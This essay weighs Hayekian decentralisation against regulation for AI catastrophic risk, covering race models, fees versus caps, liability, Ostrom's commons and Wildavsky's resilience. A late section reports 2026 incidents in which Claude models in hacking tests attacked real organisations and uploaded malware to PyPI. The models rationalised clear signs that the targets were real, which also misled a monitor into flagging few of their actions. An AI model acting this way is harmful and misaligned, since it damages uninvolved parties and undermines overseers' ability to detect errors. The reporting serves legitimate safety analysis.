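Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team considers cutting its safety by a small amount *d*. This raises its chance of winning by *d*/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so it gains *dse*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *d*, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

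*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They also do so when µ is small, because cutting corners then makes more difference to who wins.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader only needs to go fast enough to stay in front. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. When *e* is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The table gives the overall chance of disaster when µ is 2.

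| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two hostile teams that would take every precaution if kept in ignorance run a 42 per cent risk once they can see each other. News about tin helps strangers adjust to one another in Hayek's story, but in this race a team uses news about its rival to work out how much danger it has to accept in order to win. When enmity and µ are both low, however, a race in which everyone knows everything can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own strength.

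It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck plays a part. A side with a lead of 0.5 might win 62 per cent of the time if the race depends heavily on luck, and 99 per cent of the time if the race is very decisive. The paper finds that the race is safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, except when the race is highly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart relax, and this usually outweighs the danger from rivals learning that they are close. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

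Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI will be. Developers have often overtaken one another, which suggests a small lead is not yet decisive, but AI that speeds up AI research could change that. This uncertainty is another reason to let developers report to an agency confidentially, at least where a report would reveal how capable a model is.

Armstrong and his co-authors thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. In their model, a team with no rivals takes full precautions because it gains nothing by hurrying. But every team in the model already knows how to be safe and only has to decide how much safety to give up. The model therefore leaves out the main drawback of a merger, which is that fewer teams are independently trying to work out how to be safe. It also assumes that a lone team loses nothing by being slow, which wouldn't be true of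 a company with investors or a government facing an election.

A race can develop without anyone planning it, so it is another example of the harmful spontaneous order that Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison warn about.

### Forty-three games

People who understand the danger still race in role-play. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. On each turn, a team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, and it could keep some of this secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. When a team deployed the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

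No team delayed that deployment because of safety concerns, although in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the choice. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was. As the end of the game approached, they either neglected safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. Teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly in few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. When cooperation worked, it was mostly because a government had imposed it, for example by nationalizing a company.

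Ignorance does not explain this, because at least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance. The rules may explain some of it. Teams had conditions for victory, and players suffered no real harm if they destroyed the fictional world. Someone with ten minutes left to play also has little reason to wait for better safety research.

The record is also thin, since the three facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. The finding that nationalization helped is especially weak because the facilitators decided what happened after a nationalization. The refusal to delay is more convincing because the players made that choice themselves. Even so, OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra with real money at stake, though it presumably did not think it was giving up the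 race for good.

### A charge or a limit

A government that wants developers to take account of the harm can charge them for it or limit what they do. The charge should equal the expected damage to others, which was $10 billion for the early release. Faivre and Cen point out that estimates of catastrophic risk are speculative, so the government may set the charge far too high or too low. If officials put the chance of the accident at 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, they will charge $1 billion, and the developer may release the model after all. A reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute essay about central planning calls the pricing of externalities the "missing piece" and wants officials to build models that invent prices for them. Officials who did this would be acting as central planners and would need the same facts that any central planner needs.

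In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a regulator needs exactly the same information to set the right charge as to set the right limit. If the regulator knew everything, the two would have the same result. They differ when the regulator is wrong about the firm's costs, and Weitzman found a formula for whether a mistaken charge or a mistaken limit is worse. He cited Hayek on why a regulator will always be somewhat wrong.

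If a developer's model is very good at finding flaws in software, each extra customer makes it more likely that a criminal will get access. A regulator that wants the developer to turn some customers away can either cap the number it serves or charge it a fee for each one. Each refusal costs the developer more profit than the last, because it turns away the least valuable customers first. Weitzman's C'' is the slope of this marginal cost. The marginal benefit of refusing another customer falls as the number of customers shrinks, so its slope, B'', is negative.

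The regulator sets the cap or the fee at the level that would be best if its cost estimates were right. The customers then turn out to be more profitable than it expected, so refusing each one costs an extra *a*.

1. Under the cap, the developer refuses as many customers as before.
2. Under the fee, it refuses fewer, until the marginal cost is equal to the fee again. The number falls by *a*/C''.
3. Serving these extra customers brings in more profit than the regulator expected, which is worth *a*²/(2C'').
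4. It also adds more danger than the fee covers, because the danger from each customer grows with their number. This costs −B''*a*²/(2C''²), a positive amount since B'' is negative.

Subtracting the danger from the profit and averaging over all the possible cost shocks, whose variance is σ², gives the advantage of a charge over a cap:

Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²).

A positive result favours the charge, and a negative result favours the cap. In the table, σ² and C'' are both 1. The middle columns show how much the developer should reduce its refusals after a cost shock of 1, and how much it actually reduces them.

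| Slope of marginal benefit, B'' | Best reduction | Under a charge | Under a cap | Advantage of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | +0.375 |
| −4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |

In the first row, each customer adds about the same danger as the last, so the developer should respond strongly to its own costs. Under the charge it does, and it responds only slightly too much. In the second row, the danger added by each customer rises steeply, so the developer should hardly respond to its costs at all, and a rigid cap comes closer to the best outcome than the charge does.

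A damage threshold is the extreme case of the second row. Suppose the developer's security staff can watch 500 customers closely, and beyond that number criminals go unnoticed. The regulator wants about 400 customers. If it sets a fee to produce that number but demand is stronger than expected, the developer will pay the fee and serve 700. A cap of 400 prevents this, even if the regulator has no idea what one more customer would be worth. The developer knows its profits much better than the regulator does, and under a fee it uses that knowledge to choose the most profitable number of customers, which may be above the threshold.

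Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to send aircraft is inefficient because some could spare them more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would be worse, since too few planes might come.

The regulator needs a rough idea of where the threshold is. If the staff lose track at 300 customers, a cap of 400 will not help. Uncertainty about the harm does not affect the result of Weitzman's formula if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, because it hurts both methods equally. The formula therefore does not help the regulator find the threshold. The staff who watch the customers probably know best where it is, so even a good cap depends on local knowledge that somebody has to report.

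Weitzman also found that charges do better when there are many independent firms. Under a charge, the firms that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting, and the firms' unexpected costs tend to cancel out. With *n* firms whose cost shocks are unrelated, the B'' term in the formula is divided by *n*. For five developers and a B'' of −4, the advantage of the charge becomes −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1, so the charge is now slightly better.

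This averaging probably doesn't make charges suitable for the worst AI risks. A surge in demand for AI would raise every developer's profits at once, so their shocks are correlated. Averaging also helps only if the danger depends on the total number of customers. If one developer could cause a disaster by losing track of its customers, caution at the other four would not make up for it. Tradable permits have the same drawback, because one company could buy enough of them to cross the threshold. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a trading scheme for AI, but its purpose is to make AI more efficient, and the total is what matters for saving electricity.

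### Bargaining with eight billion people

Some economists would reply that people can settle disputes over such harms without a regulator. Coase made the best-known version of this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a rancher's cattle do $50 of damage to a neighbour's crops and a fence would cost $30. The rancher will build the fence if the law makes him pay for the damage, and the farmer will offer to pay for one if it doesn't. Either way they get a fence, as long as the law is clear about who has which right and bargaining costs nothing. This argument fits well with Hayek's, because the two neighbours know far more about their cattle, crops and fences than any official does.

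In the example of the early release, the public loses $10 billion and the developer gains $1 billion, so both could benefit from a deal. If everyone in the world contributed 13 cents, they could pay the developer to wait, and each would avoid an expected loss of about $1.25. But somebody would have to collect the money from eight billion people, each of whom would do better by letting the others pay. Other developers would then want payment too, and some might plan dangerous releases just to collect it. Giving the public a right to safety would not make bargaining easier, because the developer would need eight billion people to agree and any one of them could refuse. Hayek saw this difficulty with smoke, which he noted also reaches people who have not accepted it for an "agreed compensation".

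Coase stressed that bargaining is often too expensive, and that the law's choice of who pays then matters a great deal. A bargain among a few rivals is more realistic. *The IAEA Solution*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only for certain sizes of the gap between the two countries.

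A deal between two developers to slow down also protects bystanders only by chance, because the developers will choose the pace that suits them both, and each still counts only its own share of the damage.

### Suing a company that cannot pay

Another reply is to make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions. If the developer in the example expected to pay for all $10 trillion of damage, it would delay the release without any official having to understand the model. Dickinson's case for relying on ordinary law depends on liability working this way.

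But no developer could pay $10 trillion. The 1 per cent in the example is the share a court could collect from a company with $100 billion. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed defendants who can't pay all they owe. They take too few precautions because they won't have to pay for all the damage they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and would halve the chance of the accident. It would save the public $5 billion in expected damage but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $50 million, so the developer would not buy it.

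Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers letting only parties with enough money take part in a dangerous activity. This makes those who remain more careful but may shut out people whose activities would have been worthwhile. For the developer in the example to think twice, it would need to have $1 trillion to lose. A rule like that would reserve frontier AI for a few of the largest companies in the world, an odd result for a policy meant to avoid central direction. (Compulsory insurance helps only if insurers can see how careful a developer is, and at present they mostly can't.)

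In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the same problem, that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. As he wrote in the magazine Noema, a developer already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. He proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages in cases where much worse harm nearly occurred.

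Imagine that a model helps someone make a germ that injures fifty people. The court would make the developer compensate the fifty, and would then add a sum for the pandemic that the same fault could have caused. The aim, as Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for a developer to expect to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause. If the early release creates $10 billion of expected catastrophic damage and has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a near miss, the court should add

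$10 billion / 0.1 = $100 billion,

which the developer can just afford. If a near miss has only a 1 per cent chance, the sum is $1 trillion, and the developer can't pay that either. With $100 billion to lose, it would face the full cost of the danger only if near misses were a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe itself.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with risks that give no warning of this kind. He adds that it can't reach a developer whose progress frightens its rivals into hurrying, because no court could sensibly hold the developer liable for what its rivals do. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a discussion of the proposal on LessWrong, warns that companies might get rid of the near misses without getting rid of the risk. For example, a developer could block every question about mild germs but leave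 its model just as useful to someone patient enough to ask about deadly ones. The suggested remedy is to set the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also do most to prevent the large one.

A court would have to know which cases those are. It would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and Weil hopes that safety researchers will help make such estimates possible. A tax official would need the same estimate, but liability has the advantage that the court sets the sum after a trial has revealed many of the facts. For harms that a developer can afford to pay for, liability is probably the best way to combine local knowledge with a reason to use it.

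### Meadows, fishing grounds and wells

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected evidence that people can restrain themselves without a market or a central authority. Many economists had assumed that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets all the profit from an extra cow and bears only part of the damage to the grass. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had avoided this, some for centuries. The Swiss village of Törbel decided in 1517 that no one could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by counting the cows.

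In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen used to fight over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they listed the places and began drawing lots for them each September. Each boat then moved to the next place every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisherman who had waited for his day at the best place would soon notice if someone else had taken it. An official in Ankara could hardly have written the list, because it depended on knowing how the fish moved and how far apart the nets had to be.

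Ostrom thought that local groups sometimes needed outside help. Around Los Angeles, cities and companies were pumping so much groundwater that seawater began to seep into some wells. They went to court, a state agency calculated how much water they could safely take, and they used its figures to negotiate their shares. An official monitor then reported how much each of them pumped. Local users, a court and the state each had a role, and Ostrom found such nested arrangements in many of the larger systems that lasted.

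AI safety could divide the work similarly. Developers might agree on tests, since they know which ones a model can cheat on. Outside auditors could check that every developer ran them, and governments could punish any that lied. Like the fishermen, the developers are few, know each other well and expect to deal with each other for years.

But Ostrom chose cases in which the users of a resource mainly hurt one another, and deliberately left out those in which they could seriously harm outsiders. A villager in Törbel who let his neighbours overgraze the meadow had less cheese himself. Five developers that let each other skip a safety test might all earn more, while the harm fell on people who had no say in the decision. Her evidence is therefore encouraging about things developers themselves need, such as protecting their models from theft or keeping the public's trust, but much less so about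 dangers to outsiders.

The communities she studied also tended to punish a first offence lightly, which was sensible because one extra cow did little damage and a small fine was usually enough to remind its owner of the rules. A developer's first offence, however, might be the release that causes the accident.

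## Learning by trial and error when an error may be irreversible

Managing a shared meadow and discovery by competition both depend on failures that people survive. A village that fined a man for grazing an extra cow still had its meadow the next summer. When a bakery closes because nobody liked its bread, people can still buy food elsewhere, and the next baker knows what to avoid. If an AI accident killed everyone, no developer would be left to learn from it.

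### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer mainly by making mistakes. He compared two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means trying to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Wildavsky described it as "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book). Resilience is the ability to cope with a danger once it has appeared and to learn from it. For example, a law that keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop a treatment for a new disease is a form of resilience.

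Wildavsky thought that modern governments relied too heavily on anticipation. Nobody can tell beforehand which of the many dangers that experts predict will turn out to be real, and money spent on the wrong ones is not available when an unexpected danger arrives. He believed that general wealth protects people better. An earthquake in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. (Los Angeles also had building codes, though, which are a form of anticipation.)

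*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a long review of the book, sets out the principles behind this. Some uncertainty always remains. The same things bring both safety and danger, so banning a risky drug also prevents the cures it would bring. Under the "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of those parts fail.

Wildavsky attached conditions to both strategies. By Short's account, he preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. But people should sample the unknown "in small doses", and a backup is useful only if it does not fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. *Carrying the Fire* adds that resilience depends on a functioning society, with markets and institutions that pass on the lessons of failure.

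The two conditions for anticipation leave out how severe the danger is. Under them alone, society should rely on resilience even against a danger that is hard to predict and would kill everyone, which makes no sense because nobody would be left to recover. The rule of sacrifice adds a limit, since it applies only when parts fail and the whole survives. Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His argument therefore applies to a bankrupt developer or a failed safety method, but not to the loss of everything at once.

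### Two hundred trials

Suppose that each release of a model more capable than any before it has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. Any one release will probably be fine. But the chance of getting through 200 of them is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

For a 90 per cent chance of making all 200 releases without a disaster, the risk of each release would have to be about one in 1,900. If the risk were instead one in 200 and five developers shared the releases equally, each developer would have an 82 per cent chance of not causing a disaster and might find that acceptable. A single project that made all 200 releases at the same risk would be no safer than the five together, because the overall risk depends on the total number of releases.

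Defenders of trial and error expect the risk to fall as people learn. The table shows how much this learning could help and compares it with running the trials in a sealed environment.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting through 200 trials |
|---|---|
| A 0.5% risk every time | 37% |
| Each trial survived cuts the next one's risk by a fiftieth | 78% |
| A sealed test that would contain 49 disasters out of 50 | 98% |

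If people learn at this rate, the chance stays at about 78 per cent however many more trials follow. But people learn little from a trial in which nothing happens, so they would have to learn from near misses or from tests of something other than the disaster itself.

Sealing the tests helps more, and a second seal could reduce the risk further. If the two seals failed independently, both would fail only once in 2,500 times.

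Making the trials small changes the problem more fundamentally. If 200 towns each run one trial, and a disaster can destroy only the town that causes it, one town is lost on average, and the others can stop when they see what happened. This is how Wildavsky intended the rule of sacrifice to work, but the people of that town suffer. Short complained that Wildavsky paid too little attention to who suffers from other people's errors.

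Some trials are also easier to reverse than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, although this will not undo any harm the model has already done. Once the developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. The case for letting many people try things is therefore strong when the trials are small or reversible, but weak when a single failure could make further trials impossible.

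### What opponents of AI regulation take from Wildavsky

Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of the book, praises free societies for letting very large numbers of people make small forays into the unknown. Some later writers on AI have left out the important condition that these forays be small.

*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the Washington think tank AEI, uses Wildavsky to argue against SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It criticizes the bill's supporters for thinking a government committee could choose the right safety measures. It also concludes from the rule of sacrifice that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy, but doesn't mention the cases in which Wildavsky preferred anticipation. Publishing a model lets thousands of people look for its faults, but it is not a small dose of risk, and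 the copies will not fail independently because they all have the same faults.

Much of SB 1047 would also have helped people recover from errors. It would have let developers write their own safety plans, and required them to report incidents and be able to shut down the models they controlled. A supporter of resilience could have defended those parts of the bill.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who opposes most precautionary rules for technology, stays closer to Wildavsky. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he wants governments to allow experiments by default but accepts the strictest controls where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or directly threaten life. He counts autonomous weapons among these cases.

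It matters a great deal whether a harm has to meet all of these tests or only one. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but a 0.5 per cent chance of it does not make it highly probable. Thierer also wants critics to prove their case by risk analysis, which is fair for a program that screens job applicants, since an investigator can count its mistakes. For a disaster that has never happened, critics can offer only arguments and indirect evidence.

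### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

AEI also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks such arguments are worth very little. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that nobody at the time foresaw what fire or the printing press would lead to. Printing contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, he argued, yet anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

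Cowen concluded that people should approach AI with "radical agnosticism" and regard every specific future, including extinction, as unlikely. He thought people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated future would work. At some point, he wrote, a person's "inner Hayekian" has to take over. He still supported alignment work and had funded some of it.

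He then considered the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is impossible, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He thought AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity, and that China might build it first if America waited. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

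Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it would do.

Alexander tried three ways of repairing Cowen's argument:

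- Inventions have almost never come close to killing everyone, so perhaps AI is unlikely to. But a pessimist can choose a different comparison, such as the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species replaced its ancestor, and get a risk of nearly 100 per cent.
- If extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, perhaps it has a 1 per cent chance. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could shrink the danger by thinking of more of them.
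- Perhaps people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. Cowen's examples also come only from disasters that humanity survived, since nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone. When fire burned down cities, for example, their neighbours survived and learned to build in brick.

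Alexander's rule for ignorance has a flaw too. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot each have a 50 per cent chance. His estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction comes from years of thinking about the question, and others who have done the same reach very different numbers.

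He also leaves Cowen's point about staying on the ground unanswered, and it could justify going ahead. Suppose that dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war bring a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that AI would halve it. Humanity's chance of surviving a century would be 82 per cent without AI and 90 per cent with it, before counting the danger from AI itself. Going ahead would then be safer if that danger were below about 9.5 per cent. A ten-year delay would lower the chance of survival by roughly one percentage point, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by more than that. But these conclusions depend on estimates of things that Cowen says nobody can foresee, and without those estimates, radical uncertainty supports going ahead no more than it supports waiting.

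### Resilience as a policy

In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) give a more practical answer to uncertainty. They divide the ways of governing a new technology into four types, with an example of each, according to whether they act before or after harm and whether they tend to allow or restrict the technology.

| | Tends to allow | Tends to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: making a flu virus more contagious |
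| After harm | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: a self-driving car accident |

Their resilience measures include monitoring products after release, recalls, backup systems, stockpiles and "kill switches" that turn off a technology when it does harm. They compare this approach to releasing an early version of a program so that users can find the bugs. Most of these measures have to be prepared in advance, since nobody can install a kill switch after losing control of the system, so the line between resilience and anticipation is less sharp than Wildavsky's contrast suggests. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, finds resilience and risk analysis about equally suitable for such threats and warns that people can misuse either.

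Marchant and Stevens accept that precaution has a much stronger case when a serious and irreversible harm is likely, so they would allow the flu experiments only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. They favored resilience for AI because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant" and the benefits large. That was a judgment about the AI of 2017. By their own reasoning, a model that could guide a novice through the flu experiment should face much the same precautions as the experiment.

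Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, again defended resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. They think drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

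Their evidence includes cases in which real use exposed a fault that testing had not. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the test data. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading.

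Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that society limits dangerous trials. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand road tests only gradually. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation often helps to keep such trials small, so their case for resilience depends on some anticipation.

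They forecast what they call the median outcome and do not try to assign probabilities to the others. A median forecast is a sensible basis for planning schools or hospitals, but a poor one for judging a rare disaster. If a release has a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the median outcome is that nothing goes wrong.

### The tests that reached real systems

In 2026 AI models made a series of errors that killed no one. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models entered the real computer systems of three organizations in six of those runs.

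An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
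- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of programs. Fifteen real systems installed it within an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that it was real.

Supporters of resilience can point out that the damage was limited and that Anthropic learned from it. The company's pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was, and in July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It had changed its view by September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger hints that the internet was real and found that the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. They concluded that the models tended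 to explain away inconvenient evidence and pursued tasks recklessly.

Anthropic also found a mistake in how it had trained Mythos 5, which it now thinks probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It had left out some training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible, partly because employees found the version without it more usable. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. A planning committee could hardly have learned all this by collecting reports, because nobody at Anthropic knew it yet.

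Developers learned from each other without prices to guide them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search by Anthropic, which then urged other companies to check their own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the precautions the company now asks outside testers to take.

But the learning started late. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, and the company found it only in August while gathering records for METR to examine. When Anthropic tried to contact the victims of the first three, the two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. They had no local knowledge of the attack to contribute, and they had never agreed to take part in the trial.

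One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably also have missed the Mythos 5 attack. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the system flagged about 50 per cent. Resilience depends on noticing errors, and here the model's mistaken account of its situation made the monitor less likely to notice them.

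The number of runs is another reason for caution. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing 141,006 trials without a disaster, developers would need the risk of a disaster in each trial to be below about one in 1.3 million. Most cybersecurity tests could never cause a disaster, but developers can now run dangerous trials in far greater numbers than Wildavsky had in mind.

Wildavsky's own rule favours anticipation in these incidents, because an open internet connection in a hacking test is a predictable danger and engineers know how to check for one. Anthropic had relied largely on the test being isolated from the internet. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every test, state clearly what is off limits and monitor the model as it works. A regulator could require these precautions of every developer without knowing much about any of their models. By contrast, nobody yet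 knows the best way to stop a model from explaining away evidence, so it makes sense for several developers to try different training methods.

The incidents count against one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. The models were being tested, and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that it believes would have blocked the attacks. A law that covered only released products would not have applied to these tests.

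Anthropic calls the incidents "warning shots". They are good evidence of how careless a model can be and how easily a monitor can miss it. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that hides its actions or resists shutdown, either of which could make an error irreversible. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the exercise, but a model that concealed its actions might leave nothing for a later search to find.

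When Anthropic took the research model that had stopped on its own and reran it many times from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of the runs. The original incident, the most reassuring of them, was therefore misleading in seeming to show that newer models behave better once they recognize a real target.

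## Whether AI can give a central planner the missing knowledge

Since the 1960s, supporters of central planning have hoped that computers would make up for what planners don't know. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes a 1967 essay in which Lange argued that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. He called the market a "computing device of the pre-electronic age".

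Soviet officials had already considered building something similar. The Cosmos Institute essay on central planning recounts that in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for allocating resources. The proposal alarmed the US government enough that the CIA created a taskforce. The Soviet authorities balked at the cost, over a trillion dollars in today's money. Chile's socialist government tried a version with telex machines in 1971, but the 1973 coup cut it short. Neither attempt got far enough to show whether computers could replace prices.

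### What the computer would compute

Lange's board had to raise the price of steel step by step until stocks held steady. A computer with data on what every manager would order or produce at every price could have calculated the right price directly. But a car maker may not know how much steel he can save until a high price makes him try. In that case, nobody could give the computer all the numbers it needed, however quickly it could solve the equations.

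Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, make this objection to everyone who expects computing power to make planning work. They argue that Lange treated the problem as computing data, when the problem is discovering knowledge that emerges only as people exchange property. Anyone who assumes that the data are complete and that nothing will change has assumed the problem away. Some people sympathetic to planning accept much of this. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper on automated planning, calls the objection "still very valid" and takes it to mean that an ideal planner would not know what to compute.

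Lynne Kiesling adds, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, that using steel in one way means giving up what people would have gained from using it in another, and that the size of this loss depends on their preferences. A computer has no preference between using the steel for cars and using it for hospitals, so somebody has to specify what matters.

These objections defeat the case for Lange's computer, which could only process numbers that people entered, but they are less decisive against machines that learn by watching people work. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the view that huge advances in computing have no bearing on whether planning is feasible. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that the debate has revived because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive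 argument that planning is impossible in principle.

Simulations have not settled the matter either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares different planning methods, but states that it does not yet give them a common discovery problem to solve, which is the test Hayek's defenders care about.

### A café manager and her headquarters

The most careful argument that AI could weaken Hayek's case is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. The model assumes that AI can turn a manager's know-how into data that someone else can own, and it does not rely on faster arithmetic.

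Imagine a chain with two cafés, each with its own manager. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can put effort into improving the whole business. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so everyone decides how much to make by asking what they will get for it. At the end, the three divide the proceeds according to what each would add, averaged over all the orders in which they could have joined the business. (Economists call this the Shapley value.)

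Three people can join in six orders. In three, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In one, she joins second, after headquarters, and adds to what the two of them can produce together. In the other two, she joins last and adds to what the full group can produce. Her share therefore gives a weight of ½ to what she can produce alone, ⅙ to what she can produce with headquarters, and ⅓ to what she adds to the full group.

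Suppose first that only the manager can use her knowledge of the neighbourhood. If headquarters owns her ovens, she can produce nothing alone, so she has less reason to learn what people want. Owning the ovens gives headquarters no extra reason to make an effort, because they are useless without her knowledge. Letting her own them therefore leads to more effort and a larger surplus. This result restates Hayek's case for the person on the spot in terms of incentives.

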